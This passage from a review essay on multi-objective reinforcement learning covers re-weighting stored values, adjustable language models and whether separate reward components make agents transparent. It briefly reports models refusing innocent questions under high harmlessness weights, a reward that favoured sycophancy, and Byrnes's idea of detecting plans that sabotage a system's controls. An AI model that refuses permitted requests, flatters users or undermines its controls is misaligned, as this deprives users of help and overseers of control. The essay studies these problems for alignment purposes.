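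A rat that stored only one value for the lever would have kept avoiding it until it tasted the salt again. The rats must therefore have stored the link between the lever and salt separately from how much they valued salt. Millidge and colleagues reproduced the result in a simulation by giving the agent a value for salt and changing the sign of that value's weight. But planning or a successor representation would explain the rats' behaviour equally well. Millidge and colleagues prefer separate values because these need less computation and because animals without a cortex, such as fruit flies, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

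The experiment also avoids the main difficulty with re-weighting. During training, the liquid arrived in the rat's mouth whatever the rat did, so the stored value did not depend on an old policy. By contrast, the delivery robot goes wrong because the value of Left depends on what the robot does next. *Reward Bases* describes its method as immediately giving the optimal values for new needs, but its derivation uses the same identity, which assumes a fixed policy. In a simulated room where the valuable object changed occasionally, the agent adapted quickly but still needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute this to imprecise estimates, but outdated policies may also have contributed.

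Millidge and colleagues also looked for separate values in the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons resembles the error δ in temporal-difference learning, and according to the standard theory they all signal the same error in predicting total reward. The researchers reanalysed recordings of 19 such neurons from one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. In seven of the neurons, the response depended significantly on the type of reward as well as on its value. When the researchers randomly shuffled the reward types 1,000 times, no shuffle produced as many neurons with this pattern.

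This is weak evidence for the model as a whole. It comes from one animal, and most of the neurons responded to some mixture of the two rewards. The monkey also wanted both rewards throughout, so, as Millidge and colleagues acknowledge, the recordings cannot show whether the brain re-weights its values when needs change. More direct evidence comes from another experiment, in which rats that had eaten their fill of one reward released less dopamine when the lever for it appeared, even on the first trial, before they had received that reward again.

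Need seems to affect learning as well as choice. In one study, animals trained on a food signal while full later showed dopamine responses as if they had learned nothing about it. To account for such findings, Millidge and colleagues add a version of the model in which each update is proportional to the square of the current need. An artificial agent with this rule would learn almost nothing about an objective with a very low weight, so it would have no useful value for that objective if an operator later raised the weight.

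### Objectives that the designers did not foresee

In a room with 36 squares and three types of reward, the Reward Bases model stores 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for a successor representation. It needs fewer because the types of reward are fixed in advance. This means that, unlike the successor representation, it cannot evaluate a new type of reward that appears later.

Research on zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to remove this restriction. An agent first explores without knowing what its task will be. When it later receives a reward function, it has to act well without planning or further training. Many of these methods learn their own features from the data, then find the weights on those features that best reproduce the new reward. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, show that for successor features the shortfall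 from the best policy is at most the sum of three terms. The first grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest ones in training, the second grows with errors in the stored predictions, and the third measures how far the new reward is from any weighted sum of the features.

That last term is the most serious for value revision, because neither more policies nor more accurate predictions reduce it. Suppose the operator wants the delivery robot to avoid making noise near a hospital, but the robot's only features are parcels and breakages. If noise is unrelated to either, the best-fitting weights for the new objective are both zero, and the request has no effect. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) warn of this extreme case in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*. A partial match could be worse. If the noisy trips happen to have many breakages, the fitted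 weights would penalise breakages, and the robot would handle its parcels more carefully but still drive past the hospital.

*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to rewards that the features capture only approximately. These guarantees bound the performance loss by an amount that grows with the mismatch between the true reward and its approximation, so they are weak when the mismatch is large. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing richer features, but they must choose them, or a method for learning them, before they know which rewards will matter.

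Sikchi and colleagues found that a little experience of the new task can partly fix this problem. One of their methods applies the decomposition again, keeping the stored values for the part of the reward that the features express and training a small additional network to predict the remainder. For the delivery robot, this would mean keeping the values for parcels and breakages and learning only a value for noise. The method then searches the behaviours the system has already learned for one that scores better on the full reward.

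They tested this method and a second one on four pretrained systems and 64 simulated tasks, 45 of them with a humanoid body. Performance rose 10 to 40 per cent above the zero-shot result within a few tens of episodes, so the systems had already learned better behaviours than the ones they first selected. The second method also avoided the early drop in performance common in further training, but it has to return the environment to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible on a street. Neither method changes the stored behaviours, so neither could find a quiet route that the robot had never learned to drive.

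The quality of the original data also limits this approach. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that a leading zero-shot method overestimates the value of actions that are missing from its data. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from the data for a simple maze with two goals. The standard version then failed to reach either goal, while a version that lowered its estimates for missing actions reached both. Jeen also found that systems trained on a small, poor dataset and then on a better one did no better than systems trained only on the better one.

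These guarantees all assume that actions have the same consequences as in training. If roadworks close route B in the same week as the operator raises the price of breakages, the stored vector for B is wrong, and changing the weights cannot correct it. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to environments that change in ways the designers have described in advance. In a grid world with unseen combinations of rewards and movement rules, the extended method had a policy accuracy of 93.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for a method designed only for changes in reward.

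Some zero-shot methods replace the list of stored policies with one network that takes the weights as input and predicts the successor features of the best policy for those weights. This removes the error from storing too few policies, but the network's predictions can be less accurate for weights it was not trained on. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid world with 104 states, which is small enough to calculate every error exactly. The methods had similar total error and differed mainly in its sources.

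## Training one system for many weightings

An operator who expects the weights to change can prepare during training by either storing a set of policies that includes a best one for every linear weighting, or training a single policy that takes the weights as an input.

### How many policies to store

The delivery robot needs only three policies, because one of routes A, B and C is best whatever weight is given to a breakage. Researchers call such a set a convex coverage set. For every linear weighting, it contains at least one policy with the highest possible weighted sum.

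The coverage set is usually much smaller than the Pareto front, which consists of all policies that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. As Hayes and colleagues explain, the front is often infinite when policies can be random, since a robot could take route A on any fraction of its trips and route B on the rest. No linear weighting requires such a mixture, because the mixture never scores higher than the better of the two routes. If an environment has finitely many states and actions, a finite coverage set always exists.

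An engineer can find the set without trying every weight. Abels and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Hossam Mossalam and colleagues, that trains at "corner weights", where the best policies found so far tie. The robot's engineer would start with a weight of zero, which gives A, and a very high weight, which gives C. A and C tie at a weight of 1, where both score 4, and training there gives B, which scores 5. B ties with A at 0.75 and with C at 1.5, and training at those weights finds nothing better. The set is complete after these five training runs, because any missing policy would have its largest advantage at one of the corner weights.

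Minecart, the mining game from the experiments on changing prices, shows that a coverage set can stay small in a much richer environment. The cart moves continuously and the mines yield random amounts of ore, yet seven policies cover the whole range of weights. If fuel is very expensive, the cart should collect nothing. Otherwise, depending on the weights, it should favour one ore, favour the other, or quickly collect whichever is convenient. Each of these three strategies has two versions, one of which accelerates less and is used when fuel is more expensive.

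Coverage sets can also be large. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduces a test in which an agent moves down a binary tree to reach a fruit. The fruits contain different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit is best for some weighting, so a tree with six levels has 64 best policies. Each further level doubles the number.

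### One network that takes the weights as input

The conditioned network of Abels and colleagues takes the image and the current weights as input. For each action, it outputs a separate value for each objective. The agent weights and sums these values, chooses an action based on the totals, and stores the resulting rewards unweighted.

It then trains on each stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those it met earlier. For weights w, the target is

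y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*; w)

where a\* is the action with the highest w · Q(s′, a; w), and r and Q are lists with one entry per objective. Training on the current weights helps the agent adapt quickly, while training on earlier weights keeps it from forgetting them. When prices jumped every 50,000 steps, average regret with an ordinary replay buffer was 0.253 per episode. It was 0.347 for a version that trained only on the current weights, which is worse than the 0.324 of the baseline that did not receive the weights at all.

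Diverse replay, the buffer that keeps a varied selection of past trips, improved both versions. New trips first enter an ordinary buffer. When that buffer is full, its oldest trip becomes a candidate for a second buffer. The agent compares the trip's total for each objective with the totals of the trips in the second buffer, and keeps it only if it makes that collection more varied. To make room, the agent deletes the trips that add least to the variety. It keeps or deletes whole trips because a missing step could stop values from passing back from the end of a trip to its start.

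The table shows average regret with diverse replay.

| System | Prices jump every 50,000 steps | Prices drift continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without weights as input | 0.285 | 0.430 |
| Stored set of networks | 0.191 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.219 |
| Weights as input, separate values, random past weights only | 0.220 | 0.287 |
| Weights as input, one total value, random past weights only | 0.308 | 0.430 |

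A stored set of networks worked almost as well as the conditioned network when changes were rare, and over the last 250,000 steps their performance did not differ significantly. When prices drifted, no stored network had time to learn accurate values. The algorithm then discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose values it overestimated.

The last two rows are relevant to the dispute over scalar reward. Both networks received the objective weights and trained on randomly drawn past weights, but one predicted a value for each objective and the other predicted only the weighted total. In Minecart, predicting separate values reduced regret by 29 per cent when prices jumped and by 33 per cent when they drifted, so keeping the objectives separate helped even when the agent knew the weights.

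Yang and colleagues improved on the conditioned network by letting it use what it had learned under one weighting to update another. Suppose the delivery robot's network is still inaccurate at a price of 1.25. At the first junction it predicts (10, −6) for Left, which scores 2.5, and (4, 0) for Right, which scores 4. But for a price of 1 the same network already predicts (7, −2) for Left. When the robot updates the value of driving to the junction at a price of 1.25, the ordinary method uses (4, 0). The envelope method also considers the predictions for other prices, and uses (7, −2) because it scores 4.5 at 1.25:

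y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*)

Here a\* and w\* are the action and the weighting whose predicted vector scores highest under the current weights w. The envelope method makes this comparison between weightings during training, while generalised policy improvement makes a similar one between stored policies when the agent acts. Yang and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to the best values for every linear weighting. In practice, their network compares a sample of weightings. It first learns to match the separate values and then gradually shifts to matching the weighted total.

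In the tree with 64 fruits, the agent's score was on average 0.6 per cent below the best possible score, compared with 1.6 per cent for the conditioned network with diverse replay. In a five-objective version of the video game Super Mario Bros., the agent scored 321 and the conditioned network scored 163, although results varied widely between runs. Both methods did worse on a tree with 128 fruits.

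An operator may have a new overall score without knowing the weights behind it. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the trained policy fixed and searched for the weights that gave it the highest score. After 15 attempts at a task in which only protein counted, the search put a weight of 0.96 on protein. It was less reliable in Super Mario, where it was tested on five tasks, each with one relevant objective. After 100 attempts at each task, it put the largest weight on the wrong objective in two of them.

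### Adjustable language models

Developers have adapted both approaches to language models. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compare the main methods.

| Method | What developers train | Where the weights enter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | One model per weighting | The reward |
| Merging | One model per objective | The average of the models' parameters |
| Mixing at decoding time | One model per objective | The average of the models' predictions for the next token |
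| Conditioning | One model | The prompt or the network |

Rewarded Soups, a 2023 method by Alexandre Ramé and colleagues, is the standard form of merging. Developers tune one copy of a model for each objective and then average the copies:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, which must have the same architecture and starting point. The merged model costs no more to run than one copy, while mixing at decoding time requires every copy to process every token. In both methods, the intermediate trade-offs come from a formula that nobody optimised for them. Merging, for instance, assumes that parameters halfway between two models produce behaviour roughly halfway between theirs.

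In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how closely merged models match models trained directly at a given weighting. They trained versions of Alpaca-7B at six helpfulness weights from 0 to 1, with the remaining weight on harmlessness. At five weights in between, they merged the two nearest models and compared the result with a model trained directly at that weight. The average gap in the two scores was 1.14 for the merged model, 1.69 for the nearest of the six models, and 2.40 for the nearest model when only three were available. Merging was not always the closest option, and at a helpfulness weight of 0.9 it missed the helpfulness score by a wide margin. Each model came from a single training run. Rewarded Soups merges models from the two ends of the range, whose weights are further apart than those of the models merged here.

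Conditioning avoids this problem by training on the intermediate weightings. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method called Multi-Objective Control (MOC). They put the objective weights in front of each prompt and trained Llama 2 7B on eleven weightings of two objectives, in steps of 0.1. The training fit on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory.

MOC maximises the weighted sum, but it also penalises the model when its average scores, after rescaling, are too far from the weights. Each weight is therefore partly a target score, as well as setting how much its objective counts in the sum. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the model's rescaled scores should be roughly 0.7 on one objective and 0.3 on the other.

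In a simple simulation, a fisherman spends each of 200 steps either fishing or gathering wood, and succeeds half the time at both. The two totals add up to about 100 however he divides his time. The weighted sum is therefore highest when he gathers only wood, whether wood has a weight of 0.6 or 0.9. Agents trained on the weighted sum tended to let one objective dominate. MOC's target instead led its agent to divide its time roughly in line with the weights.

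For the language models, He and colleagues measured hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of the score chart covering all points that at least one of a method's results matches or beats on both objectives. A larger area is better.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| Separate runs | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.69 | 9.26 |
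| Rewarded Soups | 6.10 | 8.91 |

Rewards-in-Context writes target scores into the prompt and trains the model to imitate answers with those scores. The comparison somewhat favours MOC over separate runs, because the separate runs covered only five weightings and fewer points tend to cover less area. With both MOC and separate runs, results always followed the order of the weights.

MOC preserved this order for weightings it had not trained on. However, each was within 0.05 of a trained weighting, so the test provides little evidence about weightings farther from the trained ones.

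### Weightings that training neglects

Lee and colleagues conditioned Llama 2 7B with phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and varied how often each weighting appeared in training. When most weightings came from the middle of the range, the model learned a good spread of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same sampling produced a much narrower spread, and drawing more weightings from the extremes restored the wider one. Developers cannot easily tell in advance which weightings will be hard for a model to learn.

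A higher average score can hide worse performance at some weightings. Suppose an update raises the score by 1 at 90 per cent of the weightings in training and lowers it by 1 at the other 10 per cent. The average rises by 0.8, so training favours the update, even if an operator later needs one of the weightings where the score fell.

The team's method, MAESTRO, changes the mix of weightings during training. Before each update, the model answers a small batch of prompts under weightings from the current mix. The algorithm scores each answer against the rest of the batch on every objective, then shifts the mix towards the weightings with the lowest weighted totals. It draws a larger batch from the new mix and trains the model on that batch.

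The table shows how much training each method needed for harmlessness and helpfulness, and its score at the weighting where it performed worst. Bone Soups merges models that were each trained on a mixture of the objectives. Panacea draws the objective weights from a fixed mix and builds them into small layers added to the network.

| Method | GPU hours | Worst score, harmlessness and helpfulness | Worst score, humour and helpfulness |
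|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

Training a separate model for each of eleven weightings took 101.9 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model. Training one adjustable model therefore took about as much computation as training one model with fixed objective weights, and its trade-offs were at least as good as those of the separate models. If this holds for larger models, saving computation is a poor reason to fix the objective weights before training.

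The advantage did not extend to every task. On summarization, with quality and faithfulness to the original as the objectives, MAESTRO's worst score was −0.28, compared with −0.18 for Bone Soups. How well conditioning works may also depend on the starting model. Lee and colleagues reimplemented another prompt-based method, MO-ODPO, and got nearly the same behaviour at every weighting, although its developers had reported a wide range of behaviour with a larger model.

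Making a weight adjustable also doesn't fix faults in the reward signal it scales. On one dataset, models from every method refused innocent questions when harmlessness had a high weight, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a different reward model penalised them. An operator could reduce the refusals by lowering the weight, but this would also make the model less cautious about dangerous requests.

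### Objectives that do not need a separate control

Some pairs of objectives barely conflict, so one model can serve both. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether developers can recognise such pairs before training, using only pairs that included helpfulness. They measured how often the better of two answers under one objective was the worse under the other, which they call the conflict rate. They also measured how strongly scores for the two objectives correlated across answers the model gave before preference training. They then trained a separate model at each of several weights and checked whether the models improved on both objectives.

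| Other objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Following instructions | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

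The measurements worked fairly well for the first five rows, where people had rated the training answers. They failed for the last three, where GPT-4 had supplied the ratings. The models in those three rows wrote long, repetitive answers, and some averaged about 970 words per answer. When Tsoi and Dönmez limited repetition, the answers became 59 per cent shorter on average and scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the models generated text, though the same reward model scored both versions and may just be giving repetitive text lower scores.

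Lee and colleagues found a pair of summary objectives for which MAESTRO gave almost identical answers at every weighting. Even separate runs differed only slightly. If an operator had a control for that pair, changing the weight would barely affect the result.

### Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Suppose the delivery robot can also take route D, which delivers five parcels and breaks one item. No other route is at least as good on both objectives, so D belongs to the Pareto front. D scores 5 − p, where p is the penalty per broken item. Route B scores higher than D when p is below 2, and route C scores higher when p is above 1, so at least one of them beats D at every value of p.

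The reason is that D lies below the straight line between B and C on a chart of parcels against breakages avoided. Taking B on half the trips and C on the other half would deliver 5.5 parcels on average, also with one breakage. The front is concave where it dips below such a line. A convex coverage set leaves out the policies in the dip, and training a conditioned policy only on weighted sums does not favor them at any weight.

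If the operator cares only about averages, this loses nothing, because the mixture of B and C is better than D. Hayes and colleagues note that random mixtures of the policies in a coverage set can construct the whole Pareto front. But if the operator allows at most one breakage on any trip, D is the best route, and the mixture breaks two items on half its trips. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where patients would probably object to having their medicines chosen at random.

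Most experiments in this area do not test whether a system can reach trade-offs that no weighted sum selects. Yang and colleagues include a point like D in a diagram, but they made sure that the front was convex in one of their tests, a submarine's search for treasure. MAESTRO's theoretical guarantee covers only trade-offs that some weighted sum selects. MOC's targets might reach others, but the fishing simulation does not settle the question because its front is straight.

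Average scores are also a weak guide to a language model's behaviour. A model that refuses half of all risky questions and answers the rest without restraint could have the same averages as one that answers all of them with suitable warnings. MOC's penalty, as formulated, applies to average scores, so it would be the same for both models.

### Which revisions these methods cover

All of these methods can handle new positive weights without further training, at least approximately. For the delivery robot, this includes every possible price. A price of 0.5 is equivalent to weights of 0.67 on parcels and 0.33 on breakages, and even an extremely high price only moves the weights towards 0 and 1. Training over the whole range of weights therefore covers every price, although the robot may get too little practice with some of them.

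That range does not include a change in a weight's sign, so Tsoi and Dönmez had to train one set of models towards longer answers and another towards shorter ones.

A new combining rule is possible if the stored policies suit it. The delivery robot can still mix A and B to meet the earlier limit of three breakages on average, but the stricter limit of one breakage per trip requires D, which is not in the set. Switching between policies can also be expensive. Hayes and colleagues describe governments that plan military purchases over decades and must pay to close some production lines and open others when they change plans.

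Adding a new objective generally requires more training. With merging, developers could train one more model for that objective and keep the existing ones. A conditioned policy has no input for the new weight, so developers would have to extend the policy and train it again.

Language models are a partial exception, because a prompt can describe an objective in words. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and asked it to balance humour and helpfulness. Its answers covered a range four to five times as wide as the model's answers to the same prompts before this training. The model had evidently learned something general about following percentages. But both pairs included helpfulness, and the prompt explained humour in terms the model already understood, such as being brief and casual.

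For the models that did train on humour, an automated classifier gave higher scores to short, casual replies than to long explanations. Users who ask for more humour may therefore get shorter answers that are no funnier. The developers defined humour before training, and changing the objective weights afterwards does not change that definition.

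## Whether explicit objectives make an agent more transparent

Separate objectives may be useful even if nobody ever changes the weights, because people can inspect them to find out why an agent acted as it did. Vamplew and colleagues make this one of their main arguments against scalar reward. They write that after a failure, an agent with one objective provides little information beyond what situation it perceived and that its action had the highest expected reward. With separate objectives, people could see what trade-off led to the action, what other trade-offs would have produced, and whether the chosen policy was at fault.

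Suppose a delivery robot gives each parcel a weight of 1 and each breakage a weight of 0.5. If it stores only totals, it has 7 for route A and 6 for route B. If it stores the values for parcels and breakages separately, it has (10, −6) for A and (7, −2) for B. Its operator can then see that it chose A because three extra parcels added 3 to the total, while four extra breakages subtracted 2. This is a contrastive explanation because it compares the chosen action with an alternative. *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, 2021) proposes explanations of this kind, which would link each decision to the preferences the designers specified.

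Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). An advanced system could place a high value on a plan because it sabotages the system's controls or because it improves the system's reasoning in a way people would approve. Component values would show which reward the high value came from, however indirect the path. In a later comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, Byrnes argued that even a complicated single objective cannot let a person inspect the vector of component values.

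The argument that explicit objectives make an agent more transparent holds only if agents can learn accurate component values, these values show which trade-off drove a decision, and people can use them to find faults.

### The cost of learning separate values

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) tested the first assumption at Sony AI in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to turn each joint of a robot. SAC trains a critic, which learns Q-values, and an actor, the policy network that chooses actions. It also gives a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy from settling too early. Their version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output for each objective and one for the bonus, and trains the actor on the weighted total.

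The simplest version did significantly worse than SAC across eight simulated control tasks. One cause was the way it guarded against overestimated Q-values. SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, but the simple version did this separately for each objective. Suppose one network predicts 10 parcels and 6 breakages, and the other predicts 9 and 5. With a breakage weight of 0.5, their totals are 7 and 6.5. Taking the worse prediction for each objective combines 9 parcels with 6 breakages, for a total of 6, lower than either network's. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took every component value from the network with the lower total.

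Another problem was that gradients could conflict or differ greatly in size. SAC-D handles this with a method called CAGrad, which adjusts each update to help whichever component is improving least. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC overall, although its scores varied more. Without CAGrad, it did worse than every other version on a task with a simulated four-legged robot. Separate values therefore need not reduce performance, but simply adding outputs to an existing critic may reduce it.

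### Large values with little influence

A component value is the reward the agent expects from an objective, which can differ greatly from how much that objective affects the agent's choice. Suppose the delivery robot also earns 20 points for returning to base, which it does on every route. This bonus makes up 20 of route A's 27 points, but removing it would not change the robot's choice, because route B includes the same 20.

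Removing the other objectives one at a time is more informative. At a breakage weight of 0.5, the robot at the second junction chooses A. It would still choose A if breakages did not count, but would switch to B if parcels did not count. At a weight of 1.25, it chooses B, and would switch to A only if breakages did not count.

MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of influence for continuous actions:

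I_i = λ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖

Q is the weighted total, Q_¬i is the total without objective i, and λ is a step size. The gradient ∇_a gives the direction and steepness of the change in value as the action changes. The formula measures how much the push on the policy would change without objective i. Because the total is a weighted sum, the difference between the gradients of Q and Q_¬i is the gradient of w_i Q_i. An objective has high influence if a small change in the action would change its weighted value a lot, and almost none if its value is nearly the same for every action.

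Ideally, the measure would compare the best policy for all the objectives with the best policy when one of them is removed. That would require training another policy for each objective, so MacGlashan and colleagues approximate the comparison with a single small step. The approximation describes the current decision well, but it can miss an objective whose removal would lead to an entirely different strategy.

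### Faults that engineers found

The researchers used these tools on two standard simulations. In Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a spacecraft using little fuel. The predicted reward for landing stopped matching the actual return near the end of each episode because the simulator delayed the reward for many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stayed constant during the delay. The predictions improved markedly when the researchers added an input for how long the craft had been motionless.

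Another component predicted the penalty for crashing. Its predictions sometimes rose above zero, which had to be an error because the crash signal was never positive. Constraining the sign of the predictions made them easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's learning.

The influence measure helped with a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. The researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. With this change, the robot made more progress early on and learned faster.

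These are good examples of how engineers can use separate values to locate a fault. They are weaker evidence that the values save engineers time, because the researchers already knew these simulations well and did not compare engineers with and without the tools. SAC-D also eventually learned good policies in both simulations without the repairs.

### Whether people understand the values

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested people without specialist training. After screening, 127 of 164 recruits remained for a driving game and 159 of 164 for Pac-Man. Each participant saw several agents with different priorities and judged which objective in each pair the agent favoured, if either. Some saw short videos, while others saw still images with bars showing the component values.

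The bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, but participants still had difficulty ranking priorities with similar weights. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants identified its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time when they saw bars for decisive moments, and 44 per cent when they saw bars for randomly chosen moments. With videos alone, they were correct 26 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. For the hardest Pac-Man agent, participants who saw decisive moments scored 31 per cent with bars and 30 per cent without.

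The Pac-Man result is also partly circular. An agent with equal weights on all objectives strongly favoured ordinary pills, which had the smallest reward, because the maze contained so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore could not infer the agents' priorities from the rewards, and determined them from the agents' actions and component values instead. Participants who were shown the bars thus saw some of the evidence used to define the correct answers.

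The way the agents learned also affects what the bars mean. Septon and colleagues updated each component separately. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this method estimates how well the agent could do on each objective if it pursued that objective alone. The bars accurately show the numbers the agent adds up when it chooses, but those numbers may poorly predict what will happen.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds detail to such displays by splitting each component value by time step, so a person could see whether the predicted breakages would happen in the next few moments or much later.

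### What another trade-off would have produced

Component values are better for explaining a choice under the current weights than for predicting choices under other weights. For example, re-weighting the values of the robot trained with a weight of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that a robot trained with a weight of 1.25 goes right at the first junction.

MacGlashan and colleagues list this limit among the limitations of their own work. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) takes it into account. It divides the value of each player's action into parts for shots, losing possession and having the ball near the opponents' goal. It describes the result of changing the weights on these parts as a sensitivity analysis of the existing values, not as the values of a new policy. *Strategy Masking* (2025), which multiplies each component by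 an adjustable number, also distinguishes changing that number after training from training with the new one.

Vamplew and colleagues have a good reply, because their proposal includes a set of policies for different trade-offs as well as separate values. If the operator has stored the policies for A, B and C, they can find the correct answer at 1.25, which is route B, with seven parcels and two breakages. Explaining alternative trade-offs therefore depends on training for them, or on a weight-conditioned policy that handles them accurately.

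### Misleading labels and too many objectives

A component called "safety" predicts only the signal that its designers gave that name. If the delivery robot's sensor misses parcels that the robot crushes quietly, the breakage component will make a route that destroys parcels look safe. Displaying the component's value could then make matters worse by giving the operator false confidence.

One argument for keeping separate values is that specific predictions are easier to check. An operator can compare a forecast of two breakages with the number of damaged parcels, but cannot do this with a total score of 6. The count has to be independent of the robot's own sensor, because the sensor's readings would match the robot's mistaken forecast.

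Smith and colleagues favour multi-objective methods but raise a different difficulty. The number of ways objectives can combine to produce an outcome grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 20 objectives, each of which an action can help or harm, there are more than a million possible patterns. Smith and colleagues concede that it is "not clear" that multi-objective methods make behaviour easier to predict, and that failures may be harder to identify. Byrnes would nevertheless welcome a vector with thousands of entries, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary.

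Adding 20 signals into one reward does not remove their interactions, however. With the same fixed weights, the best behaviour is the same, but the operator has less information about it. The interactions are therefore a reason to use fewer objectives where possible, but not to merge those that remain. They also matter less for diagnosis than for prediction, because an engineer explaining one action can start with the few objectives that influenced it most. In Lunar Lander, many of the components never had much influence.

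### Readable rewards and unreadable policies

Even perfect component values do not explain how a neural network chooses its actions. What people can inspect depends on the kind of system.

| System | What people can inspect | What chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that compares weighted component values | A prediction for each objective and action | The same predictions |
| Actor-critic agent, such as SAC-D | A prediction for each objective and action | A policy network that learned from the predictions |
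| Language model trained with GRPO | Scores for finished answers | A policy network that learned from the scores |

Byrnes's proposal belongs in the second row. It separates the value estimates but leaves policy learning unchanged, because separate policies would require several times the resources. Byrnes accepts that old habits could persist after a reward disappears, as when someone who no longer cares about admiration keeps telling jokes, but argues that a system making a new and dangerous plan would almost certainly consult its value estimates. Byrnes makes this claim mainly about systems designed like the brain.

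Explicit objectives do little to make models trained by GRPO more transparent. GRPO compares the scores of finished answers and learns no value estimates, so no component predicts how a half-written answer will turn out on each objective. Developers can still inspect the reward scores, which helped OpenAI find the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins. According to Gizmodo, the company used its coding agent to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs that did not. The scores did not show that the habit would spread to answers without the "Nerdy" personality.

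### Reward models that people can read

The scores often come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Some developers make these models easier to interpret by dividing the score into labelled parts. ArmoRM, for example, has 19 objectives, but it sets new weights for them for each prompt, so there is no single set of weights to inspect.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a reward model with only one output. In both, the final score is exactly the sum of contributions from parts of the network. Nadaf ranked the parts by contribution, then by how much swapping a part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer changed the score. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork. In one Skywork example, a part of the last layer contributed most, at 5.60, but swapping it had almost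 no effect because other parts compensated. Swapping a part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31.

Nadaf used only one pair of answers for each quality tested, and the parts were pieces of the network, not ArmoRM's 19 objectives. The experiment still supports the same caution as the influence measure, that the size of a term in a sum does not show what would happen if the term changed. ArmoRM's separate objectives seem to have made some difference inside the network, because the parts that contributed most to its scores for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity overlapped less than Skywork's did.

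In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) made the reward a readable weighted sum. They turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 separately scored behaviours, such as overstating certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three open models each scored a set of answers on these behaviours and ranked the same answers according to the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

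For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. This would not have been visible in a reward model with a single output. The researchers replaced the weight with a penalty and asked the trained models to rate the same text after a user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the ratings in all three models, even for a type of text absent from training.

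This is the best evidence that inspecting a reward can expose a fault before training passes it on. The fitted weight accurately described the reward, which would have favoured answers with higher sycophancy scores. It does not prove that Gemma preferred flattery for its own sake, because the weight also depends on the 88 other behaviours, some of which may overlap with sycophancy.

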